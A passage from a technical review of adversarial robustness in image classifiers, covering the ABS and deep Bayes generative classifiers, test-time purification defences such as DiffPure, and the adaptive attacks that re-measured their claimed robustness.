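Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each model and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. For each norm, the table gives the median size of these perturbations and the model's accuracy when the attacker must stay within 1.5 in L2, 0.3 in L∞ or 12 pixels in L0. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* introduced the adversarially trained network, which was trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3.

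| Model | L2 | L∞ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Undefended network with rounding | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

No single model achieves the state-of-the-art robustness in all three norms that the paper's abstract reports. ABS has the best L2 result, and Binary ABS has the best L∞ result. Binary ABS does about as well as the adversarially trained network in L2. ABS keeps 8% accuracy in L∞, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes its robustness in that norm as very low.

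Rounding accounts for most of the difference. A black pixel stays black after rounding until an attacker raises it to 0.5, so a change of 0.3 can only flip pixels that were already grey. At 0.3, an ordinary network with no generative model keeps 64% accuracy with rounding and 0% without it, and Binary ABS scores 13 points higher than the network with rounding.

The same step helps the attacker in L2. The attacker only needs to raise a black pixel to 0.5, half the distance to white, for rounding to turn it white. This probably explains why the median L2 distance drops from 2.3 for ABS to 1.3 for Binary ABS.

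The comparison also depends on the choice of bound. The adversarially trained network beats Binary ABS by 11 points at an L∞ bound of 0.3, but that is the bound it was trained for. Schott and colleagues point out that a bound of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS, and prefer the median distance because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

### Attacks without exact gradients

The figures for ABS come from attacks run without exact gradients. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the missing gradients "might give the model an unfair advantage". To compensate, they used transfer attacks, decision-based attacks and standard gradient attacks that estimate the gradient numerically, one pixel at a time. They also designed Latent Descent, an attack for ABS.

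Latent Descent uses the images that ABS draws during its search. Suppose the input is a 3 and the best-scoring wrong class is 8. The search has already produced the 8 that most resembles the input. The attack moves the input 1% of the way towards it:

x ← 0.99 · x + 0.01 · G(z*)

The attack then repeats the search, since the best rival and its code may have changed, and takes another step. When the label changes, it searches back along the last step to locate the border more precisely. Finally, it searches along the line to the original image for a smaller change that still changes the label.

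On ABS, Latent Descent found adversarial examples at a median L2 distance of 2.7. DeepFool, a general attack that repeatedly estimates where the nearest class border lies and steps towards it, reached 2.4 with numerically estimated gradients. The Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, reached 2.6. An attack that exploits a model's structure ought to beat general ones, so Latent Descent is probably not close to the best possible attack. It did far worse on Binary ABS, where the model kept 97% accuracy against it at an L2 distance of 1.5, compared with 41% against DeepFool. Latent Descent changes every pixel in proportion to its distance from the rival image, whereas an attacker of Binary ABS only needs to push selected pixels just past 0.5.

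The three attacks gave similar distances for ABS, whether they used its scores or only its labels, which counts in its favour. On the adversarially trained network, by contrast, PGD with exact gradients left 88% accuracy in L2 while the Boundary Attack left 37%, so PGD had missed most of the adversarial examples.

The agreement is less reassuring given how much estimated gradients can weaken attacks on models whose exact gradients are available. On the undefended network, PGD left 13% accuracy in L2 with exact gradients and 37% with estimated ones. At 0.3 in L∞, it left 0% and 37%. On the undefended network with rounding, the L2 figures were 11% and 50%. Estimated gradients weakened DeepFool less, and even made it more effective on the network with rounding. ABS has no exact-gradient result for comparison, so the table doesn't show how much its estimated-gradient attacks missed.

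### A lower bound in L2

Schott and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the L2 change needed to alter an input's label. The bound follows from how ABS compares distances.

Let r be the distance from the input to the true class's reconstruction, and d the distance from the input to the closest image that a rival class's decoder can draw. An attacker changes the input by an amount of L2 size ε. The true class can still use its old code z*, whose image is now at most r + ε away, so its best score is at least

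−½‖z*‖² − (r + ε)² / 2σ²

No image that the rival can draw is closer to the altered input than d − ε, and the penalty on a code is never less than zero. While ε is smaller than d, the rival's score is therefore at most

−(d − ε)² / 2σ²

The label can't change while the first expression is larger than the second. Since (d − ε)² − (r + ε)² equals (d + r)(d − r − 2ε), this holds whenever

ε < (d − r)/2 − σ²‖z*‖² / 2(d + r)

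The last term allows for a rival whose code has no penalty. If both classes have the same penalty, the term disappears and the bound is (d − r)/2. For r = 4 and d = 6 this gives 1. After a change of size 1, the true class's image is at most 5 away and the rival's is at least 5 away, so the rival can at best tie. If instead the rival has no penalty, with σ = 1 and ‖z*‖² = 8 (typical for a random code of eight numbers), the bound drops by 8/20 to 0.6.

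Nearest-neighbour classification has the same (d − r)/2 guarantee, with training images in place of generated ones. ABS has a source of L2 robustness that doesn't depend on hiding gradients, because a small change to the input can change the distances only slightly. The bound is large if only the true class can generate an image close to the input.

For ABS, the lower bound in L2 averages 0.690 over the MNIST test set, while the attacks found a median distance of 2.3. One figure is a mean and the other a median, but the second is more than three times the first, and the robustness of a typical image could lie anywhere between them. The bound also does little to support the 80% accuracy at a limit of 1.5, which is more than twice the average bound. In L∞, the median bound is 0.06, compared with 0.23 from the attacks.

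Schott and colleagues give 0.601 for Binary ABS. The derivation does not include rounding, which can make a change larger, so it is less clear what that number guarantees about the image before rounding.

Both bounds also assume that the search finds the best code. If it misses a rival image at distance 5 and returns d = 6, then with r = 4 the calculated bound is 1 instead of 0.5. The derivation also assumes that the old code for the true class is still available, but when the classifier runs on the altered image, its new search could miss that code and return a worse one. The label might then change within the guaranteed distance.

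Schott and colleagues argue that their search generally comes very close to the global minimum because the space of codes is smooth and has few dimensions, and because they sample it before starting the descent. Repeating the calculation with different random seeds gave an error of only 0.005 on the average. That shows the search is consistent, but it could still miss a hard-to-find region every time. The bound is therefore a good estimate of a guarantee but not a certificate, which would require a proof that the decoder can't produce anything closer than d.

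### ABS does have a usable gradient

An attacker can avoid differentiating the search by holding each code fixed, the shortcut mentioned earlier. The chain rule shows why this works. A change in the input affects the score directly and also through the code that the search returns:

dℓ*/dx = ∂ℓ/∂x + ∂ℓ/∂z · dz*/dx

At the best code, a small change in z neither raises nor lowers the score, so ∂ℓ/∂z is zero and the second term vanishes. The awkward factor dz*/dx, which the attacker could only get by unrolling the search, no longer matters. What remains is

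∇ℓ*(x) = (G(z*) − x) / σ²

This result is the envelope theorem, and a model with one pixel x and one code z is enough to check it. Suppose the decoder outputs z as the pixel's brightness, and σ = 1. The score −½z² − ½(z − x)² is highest at z* = x/2, where it equals −x²/4. The derivative of −x²/4 is −x/2, which matches the formula's z* − x = −x/2.

An attacker wants to raise a rival's score relative to that of the true class. Subtracting one gradient from the other removes x:

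∇(ℓ*_rival − ℓ*_true) = (G_rival(z*) − G_true(z*)) / σ²

The most effective direction runs from the true class's reconstruction to the rival's. Latent Descent moves from the input to the rival's reconstruction, so it follows the gradient of the rival's score but ignores the true class. If both reconstructions leave out the same unusual detail of the input, such as a stray mark, Latent Descent uses part of its budget to remove the mark, which raises both classes' scores equally.

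The earlier example, with r = 4, d = 6, equal code penalties and both codes held fixed, shows how much this can matter. If the directions from the input to the two reconstructions are 60 degrees apart, closing the margin takes a change of 1.9 along the gradient and 2.5 along the Latent Descent direction. At 90 degrees, the changes are 1.4 and 1.7. If the reconstructions lie on exactly opposite sides of the input, both attacks need a change of 1, which is the lower bound.

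The codes do change during a real attack, so the attacker has to repeat the search after every step. But one run of the classifier produces all the images needed to compute the gradient. Estimating the gradient by changing one pixel at a time takes at least 785 runs, one for the original image and one for each of the 784 pixels.

The formula holds where the search has converged to a single best code. If 50 steps of Adam leave it slightly short, ∂ℓ/∂z is small but not zero, and the gradient is slightly wrong. If two codes tie, the score has a kink, and when an attacker lowers the true class's score at one code, the other may then determine the score. These problems make optimisation harder, but much less so than a gradient that vanishes or explodes. On Binary ABS, the attacker also needs BPDA to get a gradient through the rounding, with the identity function as the stand-in.

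The search can still fail to find the rival class's best code on the altered image, and ABS then keeps the correct label even though an exact search would have changed it. Much of Defense-GAN's measured robustness came from this kind of error. The effect should be smaller for ABS if its search is as accurate as Schott and colleagues believe.

None of the attacks in their evaluation uses the combined gradient. Their L2 results show that ABS resists a broad set of general attacks and one attack that follows part of that gradient's direction. An attack with the combined gradient, many steps and several restarts would be a much stronger test, and it needs only what the classifier already computes. It could use the complete reimplementation that Rauber (2019), one of the model's designers, published as *Analysis by Synthesis*, though he cautioned that he could not guarantee it matched the original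 code exactly.

### Digits that change for people but not for the classifier

Binary ABS has a median L0 distance of 36 pixels, but a person can turn one digit into another by changing fewer pixels, so a distance this large does not necessarily show robustness. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied such changes in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, their images have a new correct label, so a classifier that keeps the old one is wrong. They call the tendency to keep the old label excessive invariance.

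To make such an image, they took a test digit, such as an 8, and looked for the closest training image of a different digit, such as a 3, allowing small rotations and shifts. They grouped the pixels that differed into clusters and copied only some of them onto the 8, to produce a recognisable 3 with as few changes as possible. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. On 55 of 100 altered images, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. These successful changes had a median size of 25 pixels, and the earlier paper *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports the same figure.

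Tramèr and colleagues made more images under L∞ limits, then tested several classifiers on all the images that people now labelled differently. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with the new human label.

| Model | Few pixels changed (L0) | L∞ up to 0.3 | L∞ up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

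Both versions of ABS did worse than a network with no defence, and Binary ABS, the more robust of the two in L0 and L∞, did worst. The L∞ samples are small, since the automatic method changed the human label on only 21 of 100 images at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, but the three models rank in the same order in every column. Adversarially trained networks fit the pattern too, agreeing with people less often when Tramèr and colleagues had trained them to resist larger changes.

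The 36 pixels may be an overestimate, because the attacks could have missed smaller changes that would have fooled Binary ABS. Schott and colleagues used only two attacks in L0, and neither followed a gradient. The stronger one, the Pointwise Attack, adds random black and white pixels until the label changes and then restores as many as it can, one by one. This greedy method can easily end with a change much larger than the smallest possible one. Alternatively, Binary ABS may really keep its label until that many pixels have changed, in which case it often keeps the label after the digit has become a different one.

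The human study shows that the second explanation is at least partly true, because Binary ABS disagreed with people on 53% of the L0 images, but it doesn't rule out the first. The figures 25 and 36 are also not quite comparable, because the 25 is a median over only the images where the attack succeeded, while Schott and colleagues count a failed attack as an infinite distance. If the 45 failures in the human study were counted the same way, its median would rise close to the largest change among the successes.

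These results also affect how to read robust accuracy, which is usually measured on the assumption that no permitted change alters the correct label. If a change does alter it, the measure still counts only the old label as correct. At 0.3 in L∞, people changed their label on 21% of the automatically altered images and on 26% of those that one of the researchers altered by hand. A classifier that always agreed with people would therefore score at most 74–79% at this bound. Binary ABS scored 77% and the adversarially trained network 88%.

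At 0.4 the problem is much worse. People relabelled 88% of the images altered by hand, yet Schott and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 60% for Binary ABS at that size. The problem also affects a network whose designers had proved that it keeps at least 87% accuracy at 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues found that it agreed with people on only 12% of the images altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network's label would stay the same even on images whose correct label had changed.

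This criticism applies less to the L2 result for ABS. Schott and colleagues found that the smallest L2 changes that made ABS misclassify an image often produced what looked like a blend of the old digit and the new one, so in these cases ABS's boundary between classes lay near the human one. Tramèr and colleagues tested ABS independently but made no L2 images, so their study leaves open whether a better attack would lower its 80% accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.5.

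### Larger images

A naive version of ABS reached only 54% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images in a preliminary experiment. One obstacle is the computation needed for inference, since every additional class needs its own VAE and search. Rounding to black and white also isn't an option for colour photographs, so the L∞ results of Binary ABS don't carry over to them.

An Ju and David Wagner designed E-ABS to extend the method to more complex images. The Berkeley thesis *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification* describes two obstacles to doing this. One is that a powerful decoder can reproduce images outside its training distribution. A decoder for cats flexible enough to reproduce the detail of real photographs may also reproduce a dog. The rival's distance d then falls towards r, and the guaranteed lower bound of (d − r)/2 shrinks towards zero. A weaker decoder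 avoids this but reproduces the true class badly, which raises r.

The other obstacle is the measure of similarity. Squared pixel distance works for centred digits, but two photographs of the same object can differ in almost every pixel. The thesis reports that a different similarity metric significantly improved generative classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With suitable changes, its methods extended robust classification from simple digits to structured colour images. However, the bound for ABS follows from the triangle inequality for L2 distance, so a classifier with a different metric needs a new derivation. Its gradient is also no longer simply the difference between two images.

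## The deep Bayes classifier and how it was broken

Li and colleagues built the deep Bayes classifier while Schott and colleagues were developing ABS, and they posted their work in 2018 and published it in 2019. The classifier's encoder makes it much faster than ABS, and one version handles all ten classes of CIFAR-10. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke its most robust variant, one of thirteen published defences they defeated in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

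### How GBZ labels an image

The variants of deep Bayes differ in the order in which the model generates a code z, a label y and an image x. In the most robust one, GBZ, the code comes first:

p(x, y, z) = p(z) · p(y|z) · p(x|z)

One decoder turns the code into a label and another turns it into an image. GBY instead starts from the label and factorizes as p(y) · p(z|y) · p(x|z), so it needs no label decoder. ABS has the same structure, except that its image decoder also depends on the label. For comparison, Li and colleagues built a discriminative model, DBX, which maps the image to a code and the code to a label.

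Averaging over the codes in GBZ's formula gives the probability of a label:

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|z) · p(z|x) dz

GBZ averages the label decoder's output, p(y|z), over the codes that could have produced the image, weighting each code by how well it explains the image. The image decoder can therefore affect GBZ's label only by favouring some codes over others. The label decoder itself is an ordinary discriminative classifier. DBX uses the same formula, but a network computes p(z|x) directly.

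GBZ can't compute the integral exactly, so it samples. For each class k, the encoder takes the image and k, and returns the mean and spread of a normal distribution q. GBZ draws ten codes from q and gives each one a score with four terms:

score = −‖x − x*‖² − CE(y*, k) + log p(z) − log q(z)

Here x* is the decoded image and y* is the decoded label. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the label decoder assigns the code to class k with high probability. The last two terms correct for the encoder being more likely to produce some codes than others. The total for the class is the logarithm of the average of exp(score) over the ten codes, so one high-scoring code can outweigh nine low-scoring ones.

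For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues trained the generative model on features from VGG16, a pretrained image network, instead of on pixels. The features φ(x) are the output of VGG16's ninth convolutional layer. This gave about 90% accuracy on unaltered images, and it means the reconstruction error measures a distance between features.

Li and colleagues also added three detectors that reject suspicious inputs. Two use likelihood. The marginal detector rejects an image that is improbable overall, and the logit detector rejects one that is improbable together with its predicted label. The third, the KL detector, compares the ten class probabilities with their average over training images of the predicted class, and rejects the input if the two differ too much. They set the thresholds so that each detector rejected 5% of unaltered training images.

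### The original evaluation

Li and colleagues ran three white-box L∞ attacks on each model. FGSM takes a single gradient step, and MIM is a version of PGD in which each step follows a running average of earlier gradients. The table gives GBZ's accuracy on MNIST.

| Attack | ε = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.5% | 80.3% | 62.0% | 42.4% | 27.2% |
| PGD | 85.1% | 57.4% | 32.5% | 19.3% | 11.6% |
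| MIM | 79.6% | 27.4% | 5.6% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

PGD and MIM are similar attacks, so the gap between their results at 0.3 is suspicious. MIM's running average spans many random draws of the codes, so it probably gives MIM some of the benefit of EOT, the averaging of gradients over a defence's randomness. The choice of attack also affects how GBZ compares with the discriminative DBX. At 0.3, PGD left GBZ with 32.5% accuracy and DBX with 6.0%, but under the strongest of the three attacks on each model, GBZ scores 5.6% and DBX 6.0%. At 0.1, GBZ keeps its advantage under the strongest attacks, with 79.6% to DBX's 58.0%.

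On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the case for GBZ therefore depended on its detectors. The marginal and logit detectors caught at least 99.9% of the successful MIM attacks there, but MIM is not designed to evade them. Li and colleagues therefore designed a PGD attack that accounts for both the randomness and the detector. It treats each of the ten draws as a separate classifier, lowers the average log-probability of the correct class, and adds a penalty with weight λ when the image crosses the detector's threshold. The table shows the results for GBZ with the logit detector on MNIST at ε = 0.2. The last column follows from the two before it.

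| Weight λ | Accuracy | Share of successful attacks caught | Share of images that fool both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

Accounting for the randomness was enough by itself to lower accuracy from 57.4% to 35.5%. When the attack put more weight on evading the detector, it was detected less often, but the classifier's accuracy rose. Li and colleagues concluded that this adversary could not break the classifier and the detector together. This fairly describes the trade-off on MNIST, though at λ = 1 about a fifth of the digits were both misclassified and undetected.

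Their results on photographs fit the conclusion much less well. On a two-class set of aeroplanes and frogs, with changes of up to 0.1, the same attack cut GBY's accuracy to 29.2%, and the logit detector caught only 1.8% of the successful attacks. About 70% of the attacked images were both misclassified and undetected, compared with about 38% for GBZ. Li and colleagues suggested that the attack kept finding the same "hole", a region near natural images to which the model wrongly assigns high density.

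To check for gradient masking, Li and colleagues ran transfer attacks and the score-based SPSA attack. All were less effective than white-box PGD. On MNIST at 0.3, SPSA left GBZ with 79.0% accuracy, while PGD left it with 29.7%. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that gradient masking was unlikely to explain the robustness. But SPSA estimates a gradient from small differences between scores, and GBZ computes every score from fresh random codes, so noise can easily hide those differences. Transfer attacks are also a weak check, since even the best typically succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues.

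The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit on the perturbation, so it should always succeed, but GBZ's accuracy on MNIST never fell below 66.6% under it. The attack stops just past the class border, where newly sampled latent codes may restore the correct label.

Li and colleagues claimed that generative classifiers were more robust than discriminative ones to many attacks of the time. They did not claim that their models would resist every possible attack.

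### From a warning sign to random errors

Tramèr and colleagues worked with the released code and models, using bounds of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They first doubted the evaluation because some attacks with very large bounds, 0.5 on MNIST and 25/255 on CIFAR-10, had not brought accuracy to 0%. A bound of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every digit into the same uniform grey image. A classifier gives that image a single label, which is correct for only about a tenth of the test set. At this bound, PGD left GBZ with 11.6% accuracy, so it did no better than replacing every digit with the grey image.

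They suspected that the four terms of the score were unlikely to matter equally, and that attacking just one might be easier. They also expected an attack that fooled the classifier to need only slight changes to fool the detector. But first they tried the usual remedies of more PGD steps and more sampled codes, and neither helped. They then tried random perturbations with many restarts, which reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 50% after a few thousand tries per image.

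Random noise should not beat a gradient attack. It did here because the classifier's scores varied so much from run to run that it mislabelled even an unaltered digit 5–10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake.

A small example shows how ten draws can produce errors at this rate. Suppose a quarter of the codes for the true class score −100 and the rest score −120, while every code for a rival class scores −110. A single −100 code among the ten is enough for the true class to win, because its total is then about −102. But there is a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) that all ten codes score −120, in which case the rival wins. With 100 codes this would almost never happen. Tramèr and colleagues also suggest using more codes, though this makes classification slower.

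Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the Nag Factor. A classifier that labels an input correctly with probability p gets all of n independent tries right with probability pⁿ. At p = 95%, that falls below one half after 14 tries. The error rate probably differed a lot between digits, since Li and colleagues measured 97.45% accuracy for GBZ on unaltered digits, and it would almost certainly have mislabeled any digit with a 5% error rate at least once in a few thousand tries.

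This kind of noise makes a classifier look more robust than it is. It gives the attacker a different gradient at every step, which slows the search for an image that fools the classifier. It also inflates the measured robustness, because an altered image that fools the classifier nine times out of ten still counts as a failed attack in one test out of ten.

### Attacking only the label term

Tramèr and colleagues next looked for adversarial examples that would still work after a fresh draw. They compared the four terms of the score between the true class and the others. The reconstruction error and the two density terms were nearly the same for every class, so only the cross-entropy of the decoded label mattered.

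This is unsurprising because GBZ's image decoder never receives the label, so the encoder can produce codes that reproduce the image about equally well whichever class it is given. Training does little to change that. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen et al., 2019) points out that knowing which of C classes an image belongs to can improve its log-likelihood by at most log C. For ten classes that is 2.3, while the log-likelihood of a whole image is in the thousands.

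The new attack ran ordinary PGD to raise the label term for the true class, so that the label decoder would no longer predict the correct label from that class's codes. It used EOT, averaging over 100 codes instead of ten, and Tramèr and colleagues then tested the images on the classifier with its original ten. Accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets. On MNIST, MIM had already reduced accuracy to a similar level at the same bound. On CIFAR-10, the new attack reduced accuracy much further than the two iterative attacks in the original evaluation, PGD and MIM, which had left GBZ with 38–44% accuracy at 0.02 and 24–29% at 0.05. The new attack's bound of 8/255 (about 0.03) lies between those two.

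The attack took no account of the KL detector, which nevertheless caught only 20% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

### Matching the features of another class

Tramèr and colleagues first tried to fool the detector every time by minimising the KL divergence directly. This failed, and it was slow because the divergence involves the scores of all ten classes. They then made each input imitate an unaltered image of another class, instead of aiming at a wrong label, by pushing the input's decoded labels y* towards those the unaltered image produced. On CIFAR-10 this fooled the classifier and detector together 99% of the time.

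They then noticed an easier target. The CIFAR-10 version sees an image only through its VGG features, so an attacker can match those and ignore the generative model completely:

minimise over x′: ‖φ(x′) − φ(xₜ)‖², with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image and xₜ, the target, is an unaltered image of another class. Sabour and co-authors had introduced this kind of attack years earlier. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, it worked on four well-known image networks, and when researchers converted the altered images' internal features back into pictures, the pictures looked like the target.

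If the features match exactly, everything the classifier computes from them has the same distribution as for the unaltered xₜ, including the codes, scores, class probabilities and detection statistic. A detector that uses those features therefore can't distinguish the two images. The attack also avoids the noisy scores, since its gradient passes only through the deterministic VGG16, and it succeeded 100% of the time.

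In an appendix, Li and colleagues had warned of a very similar attack. They wrote that an attacker with access to the whole system might find a small change to an image that brings it close, in feature distance, to the images of a wrong class.

### The last ten per cent on MNIST

The MNIST version works on pixels and has no feature extractor to attack. Each adversarial image fooled both its classifier and its detector with 90% probability. Since the classifier also failed on up to 10% of its runs with unaltered digits, Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attack's remaining failures came from the classifier's own randomness. They fixed the random seed so that the encoder's output always led to the same ten codes, which didn't affect accuracy on unaltered digits. They then ran PGD on the label term and stopped at the first perturbation that also fooled the detector. This attack succeeded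 on every image.

The 100% success rate applies to the classifier with a fixed seed. An image found that way may exploit the particular codes that seed produces and fail on others. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any single image fools the random version almost every time. An attacker who can retry hardly needs such an image, because at a 90% success rate per try, at least one of two independent tries succeeds 99% of the time.

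Fixing the seed would be an unfair test if randomness really made the defence more robust. Lucas and colleagues tested three other randomised defences and found that the fixed versions kept most or all of the measured robustness. They therefore recommend that designers avoid randomness where they can.

### What carries over to reconstruction-based classifiers

The attack on the label term depends on GBZ's label decoder, which ABS lacks. ABS picks a class by reconstruction error and the penalty on codes, and these terms barely differed between classes in GBZ. GBZ hardly used reconstruction to classify, so the attack on it is little evidence about classifiers that do. GBY is a closer comparison because it has no label decoder either. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack it, but Li and colleagues' own MIM attack cut its accuracy on MNIST to 1.5% at a perturbation size of 0.3. GBY does keep the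 encoder that ABS drops at test time, so this result doesn't settle whether ABS is robust.

Feature matching also works against any other classifier that measures reconstruction error between learned features, no matter how good its generative model or how thorough its search. ABS compares pixels, so an attacker trying to match them would have to turn the picture into the other digit. But pixel distance works badly on photographs, which is why Li and colleagues used VGG features. A designer who switches to learned features to handle photographs loses the protection that pixel distance offered.

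Any classifier that relies on random draws can produce noisy scores. ABS also draws random codes, but it keeps the best of 8,000 and refines it, so its scores should vary far less than an average over ten draws.

Tramèr and colleagues left it as an exercise for readers to find out whether some of these attacks also work on other generative classifiers. They suggested two candidates, ABS and the method in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019), which trains VAEs with several layers of codes to resist attacks that make a VAE reconstruct a different picture from the one it received. They tested neither. They also noted that some versions of the techniques behind many of the thirteen defences might still improve robustness. That same year, Chen et al. (2020) attacked ABS differently in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-Based Defenses and Beyond*, by tracing the gradient back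 through the steps of its search.

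## Defences that optimise or denoise at test time, attacked again

After PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, researchers built many more defences that run an optimisation or a chain of denoising steps on every input. Like those two, most of them end in an ordinary discriminative network, but their long inner loops, random draws and slow inference hinder attackers in the same way as those of many generative classifiers. Several teams have attacked the same defences again with increasingly strong methods, and their results give some idea of how much of the reported robustness survives.

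Routine testing also leaves out these defences, as it does some generative classifiers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, excludes any model that optimises during inference, because its standardised attacks may not measure their robustness accurately. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) lists ABS and Defense-GAN among the excluded models.

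### Nine defences and the networks inside them

Croce and colleagues re-attacked nine defences that run an iterative procedure each time they classify an image. Each defence builds on a "static" network, whose weights and input would otherwise stay fixed. Some alter the image before it reaches the network, and others alter the network's internal activations. Croce and colleagues also measured the robustness of each static network alone, to find out how much the procedure adds. The table shows five of the nine defences, on CIFAR-10 with L∞ changes of up to 8/255.

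| Defence | Claimed robust accuracy | Re-measured | Static network alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon et al., denoising with a score network | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Shi et al., self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Mao et al., contrastive purification | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Alfarra et al., "anti-adversary" | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
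| Kang et al., SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |

Ordinary gradients were enough to attack Yoon and co-authors' defence. The defence makes ten noisy copies of the image, moves each one ten steps in the direction that a score network estimates will make it more probable, and averages the classifier's outputs over the copies. Its designers had attacked it with BPDA, using the identity function as a stand-in for the purification. But each step is a plain pass through a network, so Croce and colleagues differentiated through all ten directly, averaging over 200 random draws. The defence kept 33.7% accuracy, which is still the largest improvement over a static network among the nine defences.

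Shi and co-authors' defence adjusts the image until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered versions of it. Their 51.02% accuracy came from a one-step attack transferred from the static network. In their tests, one-step attacks often did better than the iterative attack PGD, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. Croce and colleagues averaged the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images on the purification path, so that the attack pushed each of them towards a wrong label, whereas ordinary BPDA would use only the gradient at the final purified image. After 1,000 iterations, accuracy was 3.7%.

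The anti-adversary defence can raise measured robustness without making the model more robust. It takes the label that the static network predicts and changes the image to make the network more confident in that label. Apart from rare numerical errors, this never changes the label, so the defended model has the same adversarial examples as the static one. But it flattens the loss, which leaves gradient attacks and score-based attacks with little signal to guide them. If the procedure raises the predicted class's probability from 60% to 99.99%, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to that class's raw score shrinks from 0.4 to 0.0001. Croce and colleagues ran RayS, a decision-based attack, with 10,000 queries per image, and accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

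The original evaluations of SODEF and the contrastive purifier ran AutoAttack on the static network and transferred the resulting images to the full defence. This weakened the attack, because AutoAttack by default returns the original image when it fails. The static networks were already robust, so most of the transferred images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues instead transferred images from APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, including those that had raised the static network's loss without fooling it. This lowered the accuracy of SODEF, which passes the network's features through a layer defined by a differential equation, from 60.9% to 52.2%. The same change lowered the contrastive purifier's accuracy from 67.0% to 63.9%, and a direct attack with BPDA and EOT lowered it to 58.4%.

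A defence by Chen and co-authors resembles ABS more closely. It adds corrections to each layer's activations, chosen by gradient descent on a reconstruction error. The designers argued that differentiating through this optimisation was too difficult. Croce and colleagues instead held the corrections fixed at their optimised values and differentiated only the final pass through the network, the same shortcut that gives ABS a usable gradient. The gradient was only approximate here because the optimisation, unlike the search in ABS, does not target the score that decides the label. The attack still worked: at a bound of 2/255, accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5% with PGD and to 5.6% with APGD.

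Of the three remaining defences, one fell from a claimed robust accuracy of 65.07% to 12.6% under APGD alone. The other two fell to 61.0% and 43.8%, below their static networks at 63.0% and 49.3%. In all, four of the nine defences made an already robust network less robust. This can happen because the test-time procedure changes the image, and an attacker can choose an input that the procedure pushes towards a wrong class. One purifier raised a weak network's robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but standard adversarial training reaches more than 40% there without any test-time procedure.

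### DiffPure and its first gradients

In 2022 Nie and co-authors introduced DiffPure, which became the best-known purifier based on a diffusion model. It adds random noise to the image x and then removes it with the model. The noising stage follows a single formula:

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ν

where ν is random noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure stops after 100 of the 1,000 noising steps used to train an image generator, when a is about 0.90 under the usual schedule. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 100 small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each, and an ordinary network classifies the result. The noise should drown out the adversarial perturbation, and the model, which learned only from unaltered images, should restore only natural content.

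At this setting, the noise on each colour value has a standard deviation about five times the 8/255 limit, so it hides the change to any single value. But an attacker can shift all 3,072 values at once in a chosen pattern. In the direction of that pattern, the noised adversarial image can lie about ten standard deviations from the noised original. The perturbation is therefore still detectable after the noising, and the defence works only if the perturbation happens not to affect the denoising. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *ADBM* that the distributions of noised adversarial images and noised ordinary ones often differ noticeably, although DiffPure assumes they are nearly the same. More noise would reduce the difference but would also destroy the content of the picture.

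An attacker who computes the gradient through 100 passes of a large network normally has to store the intermediate results of every pass, which takes an impractical amount of memory. Nie and co-authors avoided this with the adjoint method, which treats the denoising as a differential equation. It solves a second equation backwards from the output and recomputes the intermediate states instead of storing them. The resulting gradient is exact in theory, but errors in the numerical solver can make it inaccurate in practice. Using these gradients with AutoAttack, they measured a robust accuracy of 71.29% for DiffPure.

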